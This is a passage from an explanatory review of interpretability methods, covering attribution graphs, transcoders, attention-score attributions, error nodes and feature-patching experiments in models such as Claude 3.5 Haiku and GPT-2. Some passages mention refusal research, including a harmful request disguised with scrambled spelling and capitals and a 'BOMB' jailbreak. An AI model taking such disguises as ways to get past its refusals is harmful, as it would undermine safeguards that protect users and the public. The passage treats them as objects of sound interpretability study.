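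Suppose each digit adds a fixed amount to a feature's input, and the feature fires when the total is above a threshold. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same combined total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits appear in the same positions. If the feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. A feature that detects exactly the sums equal to 5 therefore needs other features between it and the digits. These can be lookup features, which each detect a single pair of digits. If each digit in the pair adds 1 to the lookup feature's input and the threshold is 1.5, the feature fires only when both are present.

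The graph for 36 + 59 includes the lookup feature for 6 and 9 but not the one for 7 and 8, which is inactive on that problem. To see the more general mechanism, the researchers examined the virtual weights around the same features. Features for saying a number that ends in 5 take input from the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and for other pairs whose sum ends in 5. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last layers. The researchers also published a tool for exploring virtual weights in their 18-layer model, whose addition features have a similar structure. The tool covers 2,931 features that are prominent on addition problems.

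They also tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the rest of the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two paths are separate than for any exact account of the digits.

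The researchers admit they made many mistakes labelling these features from text examples alone. They thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums that end in 5, because of the text that followed it. The grids distinguish the two, because the sum feature also fires on 7 + 8. The connections do too, because the lookup feature feeds the sum feature.

Other labels were wrong because a few inputs were common in the text sample, so some features seemed to respond only to those inputs. Ameisen and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for refusal features, which nobody can plot on a grid. They suspect broad labels such as "harmful request" combine features that have different roles at different depths.

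### The same lookup feature outside arithmetic

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also fires on text that doesn't look like addition. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also fires in academic references, such as just before the year in "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995".

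The connections explain the reference, which is puzzling from the examples alone. It is to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before the founding, gives 1995. The researchers traced a graph back from the year and found five features they had already seen in plain sums. Two groups of journal features also contributed, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for founding years that end in 0.

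Interventions on the lookup feature supported this explanation. Suppressing it had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but its effect through the sum features was strong enough to change the prediction. Replacing it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The lookup feature would have looked unimportant in a view that showed only its direct connection to the output.

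A lookup feature's role can also depend on the rest of the prompt. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly gives 27. According to the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to say "9", as they would in a plain sum. Because the prompt has a further step, they also feed features that use the 9 in the multiplication. A neighbourhood computed on plain addition problems would show the push towards "9" but could miss the link to multiplication.

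### What a narrow domain gains and costs

The researchers could read the virtual weights around the addition features because they had first removed features that rarely or never fire on addition. This left far fewer chances for accidental matches. If one weight in a million were large by chance, a centre feature would have about ten such neighbours in a dictionary of 10 million features, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance of having even one among 2,931 features.

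The filter doesn't remove every interference weight, because it selects individual features, not pairs. A feature for sums near 20 and another for sums near 180 could both pass even though they never fire on the same problem. But the grids show exactly when each feature fires within the domain, so a researcher can spot such a pair.

Dunefsky and colleagues used an even smaller domain to study how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They ran all 100 versions of the prompt, from 1700 to 1799, and picked the features in one late MLP whose activations varied most. They then followed weight-based connections from these features back through a single attention head to features in the first layer. The tokens that most directly activated those early features included two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000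 tokens are two-digit numbers.

The researchers had already used a path search on one prompt to find which attention head mattered, so they could include that head in a weight-based view, which otherwise covers only the direct route. Each late feature they reached this way responds to a range of years and makes the years after that range more likely. Without a narrow task, knowing which heads to include would be much harder.

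The main drawback is that a filtered view describes a feature only within the chosen domain. The features for journals founded around 1960 presumably don't fire on "calc: 36+59=", so a view limited to addition problems would omit them and wouldn't explain why the lookup feature fires in a reference. Lindsey and colleagues also leave open how the model detects that a reference or a table calls for addition.

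Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found the weights between features mostly hard to understand. They attribute this to interference weights and to connections that run through attention heads. They report success in finding the inputs to harmful-request features, but they used TWERA for that search instead of raw virtual weights.

### Guessing what a feature does from its connections

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn about a feature from its connections alone. They picked nine features at random from the ninth of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers and tried to work out what each one responds to before looking at any text that activates it. They argue that a researcher who has already seen the examples may look only for connections that fit them.

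The rules let the researchers run path searches on prompts that strongly activate the chosen feature, as long as they didn't see the text. They could also use anything calculated from the weights alone. For example, when a path led to a feature in the first layer, they could list the tokens that most directly activate it.

For one feature, the paths led back to a semicolon at the current position, a year such as 1973 just before it, and a surname and an opening bracket before that. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at its top examples and found text such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

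For another feature, the upstream features at the current token were for "interview" and "interviewed", so the word could be a noun or a verb. Those at earlier positions were for "In" and for words such as "said" and "allegedly". This suggested that the feature fires on phrases like "said in an interview", and the examples were consistent with that guess.

The table lists all nine guesses, with the researchers' own verdicts.

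| Guess from the connections | What the examples showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The single word "All" | The same | Success |
| "Said" or "told" in an interview | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Largely unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
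| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, in text of any kind | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader feature that depends on nearby context | Failure |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Chemistry, psychology and economics as well | Failure |

The citation feature shows how connections can correct an impression from examples. Many of its top examples have a comma between the surname and the year, but no path led to a comma feature. When the researchers tested the feature with and without the comma, its activation was almost the same: 12.5 for "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 for "(Leisman 1976;". Someone who read only the examples could easily have included the comma in the feature's description.

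For the "caught" feature, by contrast, the connections suggested synonyms such as "captured", but the top examples contained only forms of "caught", always as a participle. The feature's activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the first activation fell to 16.5 and the second rose to 9.0. The transcoders had lost much of the distinction, so connections traced through them could not fully explain it.

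In the "with a total estimated" case, the guess fitted many of the strongest examples but few of the weaker ones. The researchers had based it on three prompts that all strongly activated the feature. Any neighbourhood built from a few such prompts runs the same risk, because the feature's weaker activations may have other causes.

First-layer features often stand for single words, so seeing which of them are active on a prompt can reveal much of its text. The researchers allowed themselves to look at these activations when studying the citation and "caught" features, but not the other seven. The interview result is therefore better evidence for the method than the citation result.

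One of the five successes is also a correct guess that a feature is mostly unclear, which is little evidence of how well connections explain a clear one. Nine features from one layer of a small model are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the researchers chose them at random and reported every result. The Haiku cases are harder to generalise from, because Lindsey and colleagues selected their published examples from successes. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

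### Animal features in an image classifier

The car detector that Chris Olah and colleagues described in 2020 is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Polysemantic neurons limited this kind of analysis in the network's later layers. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used SAE features instead of neurons to trace connections through three successive later layers.

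The middle layer of the example contains a feature for animal faces. Two features in the previous layer feed into it, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right. In the next layer, the face feature connects to a feature for fluffy white dog fur and two features for dog legs. Each layer of InceptionV1 takes its input from the layer before it, so this neighbourhood has a depth of one on each side.

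The upstream connections suggest that the network detects animal faces from both sides by combining two detectors, one for each direction. Images of animal faces wouldn't show this. The downstream connections to leg features are harder to interpret, since a face has no obvious role in detecting a leg. The face feature may provide evidence that an animal is present, which makes the leg features more likely to fire.

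Bozoukov describes two ways to find such connections. One multiplies the directions of two features by the weights between their layers. The other removes the activation at the image position most related to the first feature and finds the position in the next layer that changes most. It then uses cosine similarity to choose the feature that best matches the activation there. The second method shows that one position affects another, but not that the matched feature changed.

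The paper reports no test of the whole chain. A researcher could suppress the left-facing feature and check whether the face feature still responds to animals facing right. Without such a test, the chain remains a plausible mechanism based on one selected example.

Transcoders would avoid the matching step in models with MLPs. *DifFRACT* compares them with SAEs at three depths of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], separately for its image and text parts. With a similar number of active features, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs or slightly more accurate in all six comparisons.

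### Starting from every feature in a layer

Researchers usually begin with a feature they can already name, which may bias what they find. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) avoids this choice by starting from almost every feature in one layer of a model trained on single-cell biological data. The researchers switched off 4,065 features in layer 5 one at a time, leaving out only those that rarely fire, and measured the effect on features in layers 6, 11 and 17, using 20 cells.

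A connection counted when the later feature changed consistently and by more than half a standard deviation. This gave 1,393,850 connections, compared with 52,116 in an earlier study that started from 30 selected features. Half of the layer-5 features affected 284 or fewer later features. One affected 2,138, and eight affected none.

These connections have no fixed depth. An effect on layer 17 may have passed through many features, and the experiment measures only the total change. The results therefore show which features have wide downstream effects, but not the steps in between.

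The counts also suggest that selected features may be unusual. The 30 features in the earlier study averaged about 1,700 connections each, compared with 343 in the full survey. The two studies may have covered different layers, so selection may explain only part of this gap. But if features with recognisable meanings tend to have more connections, a researcher who studies only those will overestimate the typical number.

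## Causes that the neighbourhood does not show

Even a survey that starts from every feature in a layer can find only the kinds of cause its method can represent. In an attribution-based view, a cause must be an active feature, a token or an error node, and must act by adding to another feature's input. Some causes don't work this way, so the view omits them no matter how many steps it covers.

### What determines the attention pattern

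When a prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and breaks off in the next sentence after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for this answer has direct edges from features for the word "Sally" to features that promote saying it. These edges show that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it copied that word rather than another. The likely reason, based on work on much smaller models, is induction, in which certain attention heads attend to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. The word "Aunt" affects the answer by directing attention, and the graph has no edge for that effect.

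The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice example. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)", but leaves out the step where the model identifies 1945 as correct. The researchers separately found three features that fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

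A word that acts mainly through attention can also look unimportant. In the graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group" acronym, "National" had little influence on the answer, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns. Many researchers still accept leaving out these effects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, freezes attention patterns and notes that the resulting direct effects are exact but exclude features' impact on the patterns.

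The patterns are hard to include because they depend on products of features. A head's attention to an earlier position starts from a score, which the head computes from the residual stream at both positions:

$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, (v_i^\top W v_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $x_q$ is the stream at the current position (the query), $x_k$ is the stream at the earlier position (the key), and $W$ is the head's fixed matrix. Feature $i$ is active at the query and feature $j$ at the key, with activations $a$ and directions $v$. Each term depends on a pair of features, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

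Suppose a feature for "Aunt" has an activation of 2 at the end of the prompt, a feature for names of aunts has an activation of 3 on "Sally", and the matrix links them with a strength of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If all other pairs add 1, the total for "Sally" is 4. The head turns scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. If the only other position has a score of 1, "Sally" gets e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or 95 per cent of the attention. Without this pair of features, it would get 50 per cent.

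### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, compute these terms, which they call QK attributions after the query and the key, and list the largest. With a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs to rank for every pair of positions. They therefore also calculate how much each head contributes to a given edge, so that a researcher knows which heads to examine.

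That second calculation is impractical between distant transcoder features. If a model has 32 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can take 33⁵, or about 39 million, routes, because in each layer it can pass through any one of the heads or bypass them all. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. However, this puts MLPs between the features again, so the attributions through them are no longer linear. Each edge also spans only one layer, so a view of depth three covers only three layers.

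For "Aunt Sally", the important heads seem to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers took the 3 to 10 per cent of heads that contributed most to the edge and suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally", only where they affected those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on many heads to get this result, possibly because later heads compensate when one stops attending.

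In the multiple-choice question, the heads generally attended to features for correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and they report that the experiments supported the mechanism.

In a third case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties of things is active only for yellow, and a feature for statements that clash is active only for red. Tracing upstream from either feature leads to much the same mixture of features on the word "banana", and the small differences between the two mixtures don't explain the different answers. The answer depends on which attention heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another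 set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query-side input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

QK attributions explain the score for one position, but a head's attention to that position also depends on the scores of all the others. In the worked example, if the other position's score rises from 1 to 4, the weight on "Sally" falls from 95 to 50 per cent, even though the score for "Sally" stays the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.

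### Replacing or simplifying the attention layers

The model's own heads may also be poor units of explanation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) argues that attention has its own form of superposition, in which a head can do several jobs and share each of them with other heads. The paper replaces each attention layer with a trained layer, called Lorsa, that has thousands of simpler heads, each writing in a single direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, a layer with 32 heads becomes one with about 32,000, of which 128 are active on each token. About a quarter of the learned heads were spread across several original heads.

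In the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. A standard attribution graph could show information about 36 reaching the end of the prompt, but it would combine the three heads' contributions in the same edges.

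Neuronpedia now offers graphs that contain both transcoder features and Lorsa heads for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). When a user selects a Lorsa head, the site lists the pairs of features that contribute most to its attention. The announcement gives no figures for how often experiments confirm these explanations. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, then attributes attention scores to those parts.

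Retraining the model can also reduce the amount of attention there is to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to use as few connections between tokens as possible while keeping its prediction error almost the same. The retrained model used only 0.22 per cent of these connections. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80 per cent of the link from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Across ten graphs, explaining 90 per cent of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions.

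These results explain the retrained model. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, the retrained model needed 9 heads and the original needed 61, so retraining changed how the computation is spread across heads. Researchers can use the simpler, retrained model to form a hypothesis about why the original GPT-2 attended to a word, but they still have to test it on the original.

### Where upstream tracing runs into an error node

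Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know how Haiku recognised 1945 as the correct answer. They found plausible sources, including features for the end of World War II, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens and they could not work out the mechanism in more detail.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the transcoder does not show how the MLP produced the unreconstructed part of its output. Upstream tracing therefore stops at an error node, whatever depth is chosen.

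The unreconstructed part is substantial even in large dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for their largest on Haiku. The error can be much greater on unusual text. In one test, a user asked Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with erratic capitals and scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. The graph showed refusal-related features at the start of the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

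The method's failure on disguised requests is a problem because researchers studying refusals are likely to care about them. The CLT probably does badly on these requests because they look so unlike typical text. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

An error node at least has a layer and a token position. If most of the untraced input comes from errors on one scrambled word, a researcher can respell that word and see whether the centre feature still fires. This narrows down where the cause is, though the MLP at that position may have been processing information that attention brought from other positions.

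Better dictionaries reduce the problem slowly. Ameisen and colleagues found large but diminishing returns from adding features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a transcoder that can divide a fixed number of active features between layers differently for each token. With 360 active features per token, the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error node was 0.04 higher than when each layer had a fixed number, and completeness was only 0.008 higher.

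Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more traceable graph. In the same comparison, the design with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest share of influence traced, because its 452 active features per token gave influence more routes around the errors. In GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that adding a linear connection to per-layer transcoders improved reconstruction but not the traced share. They suspect that the connection passes earlier errors on to later layers.

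### Features that stay silent

A model can also give an answer because a feature was inactive, and attribution graphs leave inactive features out. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features stay off, which is part of why the model answers.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives an input of 2 from features for a question and −3 from a feature for well-known people. Its total input is −1, so its activation is zero and it doesn't appear in the graph. A researcher who centres the graph on the feature for well-known people may see it feed features for basketball, but won't see that it let the model answer by suppressing the "can't answer" feature. More depth won't show this suppression, because a feature with zero activation has zero attribution to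 everything downstream.

If the researcher already suspects the silent feature, she can add it to the graph by hand and look at its inputs, which makes the −3 visible. But it is hard to know which feature to add when a dictionary has tens of millions of inactive ones.

Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the choice by comparing pairs of prompts, one naming someone the model knows, such as Michael Jordan, and the other naming an invented person, "Michael Batkin". They concentrated on features that were active on at least one of the two prompts. This comparison can reveal a "can't answer" feature that is active for Batkin but not for Jordan, and the researcher can then look for whatever lowered its input in the Jordan prompt.

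Comparing two prompts works well when there is an obvious contrast to draw. It finds nothing if the feature is inactive on both prompts, and it can pick out irrelevant features if the prompts differ in other ways, such as only one of them evoking sport. It also requires guessing what matters before the search begins, whereas exploring a network is appealing largely because it can reveal causes nobody had thought of.

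Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility of a less directed search, which would switch off active features one at a time and record which silent features come on. This would take 2,000 runs on a prompt with 2,000 active features, and the list of features that come on might be long, since Li found that zeroing one SAE feature often changes which others are active. The search would also miss a feature that two others suppress independently. If a second feature also contributed −3 to "can't answer", removing either one would leave the input at −1. Collecting statistics over many prompts would not help either, because TWERA gives no weight to inhibition that keeps its target off.

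Neuronpedia also lets users switch on a feature that isn't in the graph. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) added a California feature to the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model would use the California feature if it were active, but not why the feature was silent on the original prompt. Something may have been suppressing it, or nothing may have activated it. To tell which, a researcher can add up the silent feature's positive inputs and compare the total with its threshold. The "can't answer" feature has 2 in positive inputs, so if its threshold is 0.5, it would have fired without the inhibition. If the total is below the threshold, the feature would have been silent even without inhibition.

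### When the centre feature is only part of the unit

A dictionary can divide one working unit among many features, so the centre feature may not be a sensible thing to study by itself. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a "say 'during'" feature would be. They found that each feature fired on only some of the prompts.

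The features also became more specific as the CLT grew. A larger dictionary, the remedy for error nodes, captures more of the model's computation but may split it into smaller pieces.

Suppose four features each contribute 0.3 to the score for "during" on some prompt. A view centred on one of them shows only a quarter of their combined effect and only that feature's upstream causes. If the other three are in the same layer, they won't appear at any depth, because features in the same layer don't connect and the search doesn't trace the other inputs of downstream features. To find them, the researcher has to list the other features that feed the same targets.

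Splitting can also make a general feature miss some of the cases it should cover. If a dictionary has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its feature for US cities may stop firing on those two, which is called feature absorption. The neighbourhood around the US cities feature would then not show how the model handles the country's two largest cities.

Features can also be too broad. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues found on the words "Michael Jordan" fires more strongly on the word "synergy". This hardly matters on a basketball prompt, but a view averaged over many prompts would mix two unrelated sets of neighbours.

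The usual workaround is the supernode, a group of features that a researcher treats as one node. The edge from a supernode to a later feature is the sum of its members' edges. Ameisen and colleagues choose members that fire in similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar connections, depending on the claim they want to make about the prompt. They generally want the members to strengthen one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Otherwise the sum can be misleading. For example, if one member contributes 1.0 and another −0.8, the supernode appears to have a weak effect of 0.2.

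There is no single correct way to group features. A researcher might want to separate the three "digital" features from the acronym prompt when studying a question about digital cameras, where more than the first letter matters. Someone who expects a simple mechanism can usually group the features so that one appears. The researchers acknowledge that grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes prompts hard to compare, because different members of a group may be active on each.

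Software can reduce the labour of grouping features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that produces labelled supernodes from a finished graph. The method uses only the features already in the graph, so it can't restore a distinction missing from the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues expect a real solution to need dictionaries with several levels of detail, and point to "Matryoshka" SAEs as one attempt.

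Sometimes it isn't clear whether separate features belong to a single unit. Some models, for example, appear to find a rhyme for "bent" using features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" alongside features for "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split up one good rule. For addition, other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. Those features may be pieces of a continuous structure that the transcoder has broken up. If so, a neighbourhood around the lookup feature for 6 and 9 describes one piece accurately but gives little idea of the whole.

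### Which gaps more depth can close

Adding more steps to the neighbourhood helps when the missing cause is connected to it and lies just beyond its edge. In an unpruned graph, the larger neighbourhood then traces a greater share of the centre feature's input back to tokens, until the only untraced input comes from error nodes.

That share doesn't show whether attention or silent features have been left out. For "Aunt Sally", it could reach 100 per cent with the word "Sally" as the only source, because the calculation takes the attention weights as given. A silent feature contributes zero, so leaving it out doesn't lower the share. The share also doesn't show that the centre feature is one of four doing the same job.

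Changing the prompt can reveal some of these gaps. Suppose the graph gives the first "Aunt" almost no influence, but replacing it with "Uncle" makes the model stop predicting "Sally". Then "Aunt" affects the prediction through something the graph leaves out, and a researcher can compute QK attributions for the attention heads involved.

Once the view includes those connections, going deeper becomes useful again. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the first step back from the heads that fetch the name leads to features on "Sally" that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Finding out how "Sally" got that mark takes another step back, to the first "Aunt" and to a second group of heads, which match a first name with the title in front of it.

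## Testing the neighbourhood by changing features

Each line in a neighbourhood is a prediction about how one feature affects another, so if one feature drives another, suppressing the first should weaken the second. A researcher can test this by suppressing or amplifying the first feature in the original model, running the model again, and checking whether the neighbours' activations change in the predicted direction and by roughly the predicted amount. The test has to use the original model because the predictions came from the replacement model.

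### Constrained patching step by step

In the refusal example, the pathogen feature has an activation of 2, reads the residual stream at layer 5 and writes at layers 5 and 6. It supplies 1.6 of the harmful-request feature's input of 1.8 at layer 7. Constrained patching, the procedure that Ameisen and colleagues mostly use, would test the removal of the pathogen feature like this:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the feature activations and the output of every MLP.
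2. Choose a new value for the feature, in this case 0.
3. Choose a range of layers to patch, in this case 5 and 6, and work out the new MLP outputs. The feature wrote 2 × (1, 0, 0.5) at layer 5 and 2 × (0.5, 1, 0) at layer 6, so subtract (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) from the recorded outputs.
4. Run the model again with the MLPs in layers 5 and 6 fixed at these new outputs and the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values. The MLPs from layer 7 onwards respond normally.
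5. Compare the later features and the model's output with the first run.

Constrained patching holds the MLP output at layer 6 fixed, so the scientific-writing feature in that layer keeps contributing −0.5 even though it should have switched off. As a result, the harmful-request feature's input falls to 0.2 and it switches off. Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range, which removes the −0.5 and leaves the harmful-request feature firing at 0.7. Constrained patching is a cleaner test of one connection, but iterative patching includes more of a change's effects.

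A simpler procedure would subtract the pathogen feature's output at each layer while the model runs, without holding anything fixed. This risks counting the same effect twice. The real MLP at layer 6 may output less information about pathogens because layer 5 did, and the feature's layer-6 output vector may describe this same change. Subtracting that vector would then remove the information a second time.

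Constrained patching avoids the double count, but its result depends on where the layer range ends. In the acronym prompt, features for the word "Analytics" affect the answer "DAG" mostly through other features in layers 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing them to level off as the range approached layer 13 and to shrink if it extended further, because the patch would then hold the intermediate features fixed. In most experiments they try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which is a reasonable way to find an effect but also makes the test easier to pass.

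### Why a direct link is a weak test

An experiment with frozen attention patterns is almost certain to confirm a direct link, as an earlier section explained. The fall from 1.8 to 0.2 is therefore hardly any evidence that the neighbourhood is right.

Measuring the effect on the apology feature is more informative. The harmful-request feature supplies 0.9 of the apology feature's input of 1.2, so switching it off should reduce that input to about 0.3. If the apology feature is in layer 12, the real MLPs in layers 7 to 11 also respond to the change, and the replacement model may approximate them poorly. If the input stays near 1.2, either something in those layers has made up the difference or the harmful-request feature mattered less than the graph suggested.

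This kind of experiment can therefore refute almost nothing in a depth-one neighbourhood. A researcher who displays only one step has to either measure effects two or more steps away or let the attention patterns change, which makes even the direct link uncertain. In the "BOMB" jailbreak described earlier, the refusal appeared only when the patterns were free to change.

Predictions of no effect are useful too. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from Jordan's name. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of either path, the score for "basketball" changed a lot, but the features on the other path changed comparatively little. A general disruption of the model would probably have weakened both paths.

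### How often the predictions hold

Case studies like this one cover only a few chosen links. For a broader picture, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature, one at a time, in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the output, summed over all its paths, predicted this change better than its direct connection to the output did, and the size of its activation was the worst predictor of the three.

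They then did the same for pairs of features, comparing the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with the measured change in the later feature, as a fraction of its original activation. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at ordering effects from weak to strong. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

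The correlation doesn't test whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right, because the researchers took the absolute values of both quantities. It also doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are correct. The researchers patched each feature's own layer and the next two, so some pairs must have been direct neighbours whose link the method nearly guarantees. The correlation could well be lower for pairs several steps apart.

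In a third experiment, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared how the models' internal states changed at each later layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4, where an error of 0 would be a perfect prediction. If the error is relative to the size of the real change, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even with the best possible length. Nearly all of the error at that layer would then come from the prediction's direction.

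The discrepancies grew a great deal over further layers. The predicted direction of the change became less accurate gradually, while the predicted size could be badly wrong. The researchers suspect the normalising factors, which the local replacement model keeps fixed and the original model recalculates. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations more accurately, but their predictions were slightly worse on direction and worse on size. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction and had a lower error one layer after the change, but their errors built up slightly faster.

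One step can cross many layers, so the number of layers between two features is probably a better warning sign than the number of steps. An effect that takes three steps across five layers may be easier to predict than one that takes two steps across fifteen.

These results look worse than those of the case studies, in which the experiments usually came out as expected. This may be partly because the tests in the case studies are easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually change several features at once, check only whether the other features go up or down, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

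### Suppressing a feature beyond zero

Setting a feature to zero often has no visible effect on the output, even when the feature has an important role in the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. In the acronym prompt, multiplying the "say _A" feature by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, and a larger effect appeared at −5. The "say _A" group contained only this one feature, whereas the "say D_" group contained six. The "say _A" feature also acts on the answer indirectly, through features for "say DA_".

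The researchers suspect that the experiments capture only part of each mechanism. Suppose the apology feature has a threshold of 0.5 and an input of 1.2, with 0.3 coming from each of four features that do the same job. If a researcher has found only one of the four and turns it off, the input falls to 0.9 and the apology feature stays active.

| Multiplier for the one feature | Its contribution | Apology feature's input | Does the apology feature fire? |
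|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| −1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| −2 | −0.6 | 0.3 | No |

At −2, the one feature cancels part of what the other three contribute. The experiment shows that the apology feature depends on this kind of information, but it greatly overstates the role of the one feature, which supplies only a quarter of the input.

Negative values also put the model in a state it may never otherwise reach, since these features are never negative in normal use. A large negative change can affect unrelated features whose input vectors overlap with the one being changed. If −5 is the first strength that works, random features might also work at −5, so the researcher needs to test some at that strength. She should also report the effect at every strength she tested. An effect that grows steadily from small changes is easier to interpret than one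 that appears suddenly at an extreme value.

### Predicting which neighbours switch on or off

Li tested predictions over the shortest possible distance, from an SAE at one layer of a small Pythia model to the SAE at the next. Zeroing one feature usually changes which features a TopK SAE keeps, so a graph that selects the features again after the predicted change has a much smaller error than an ordinary attribution graph. On the pair described earlier, the error was 0.121 for this corrected graph and 0.739 for the ordinary one, where predicting no change scores 1. Of the features the corrected graph predicted would switch on, 80 to 90 per cent did, and it correctly predicted 82 to 92 per cent of all the features that switched on.

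The corrected graph predicted features better than the ordinary graph but predicted the model's resulting behaviour worse. Li put each graph's predicted features back into the model on a subject-verb agreement task. Across 4,893 interventions, the ordinary graph's predictions of the change in the model's preference were off by 0.146 on average. The corrected graph's were off by 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change at all.

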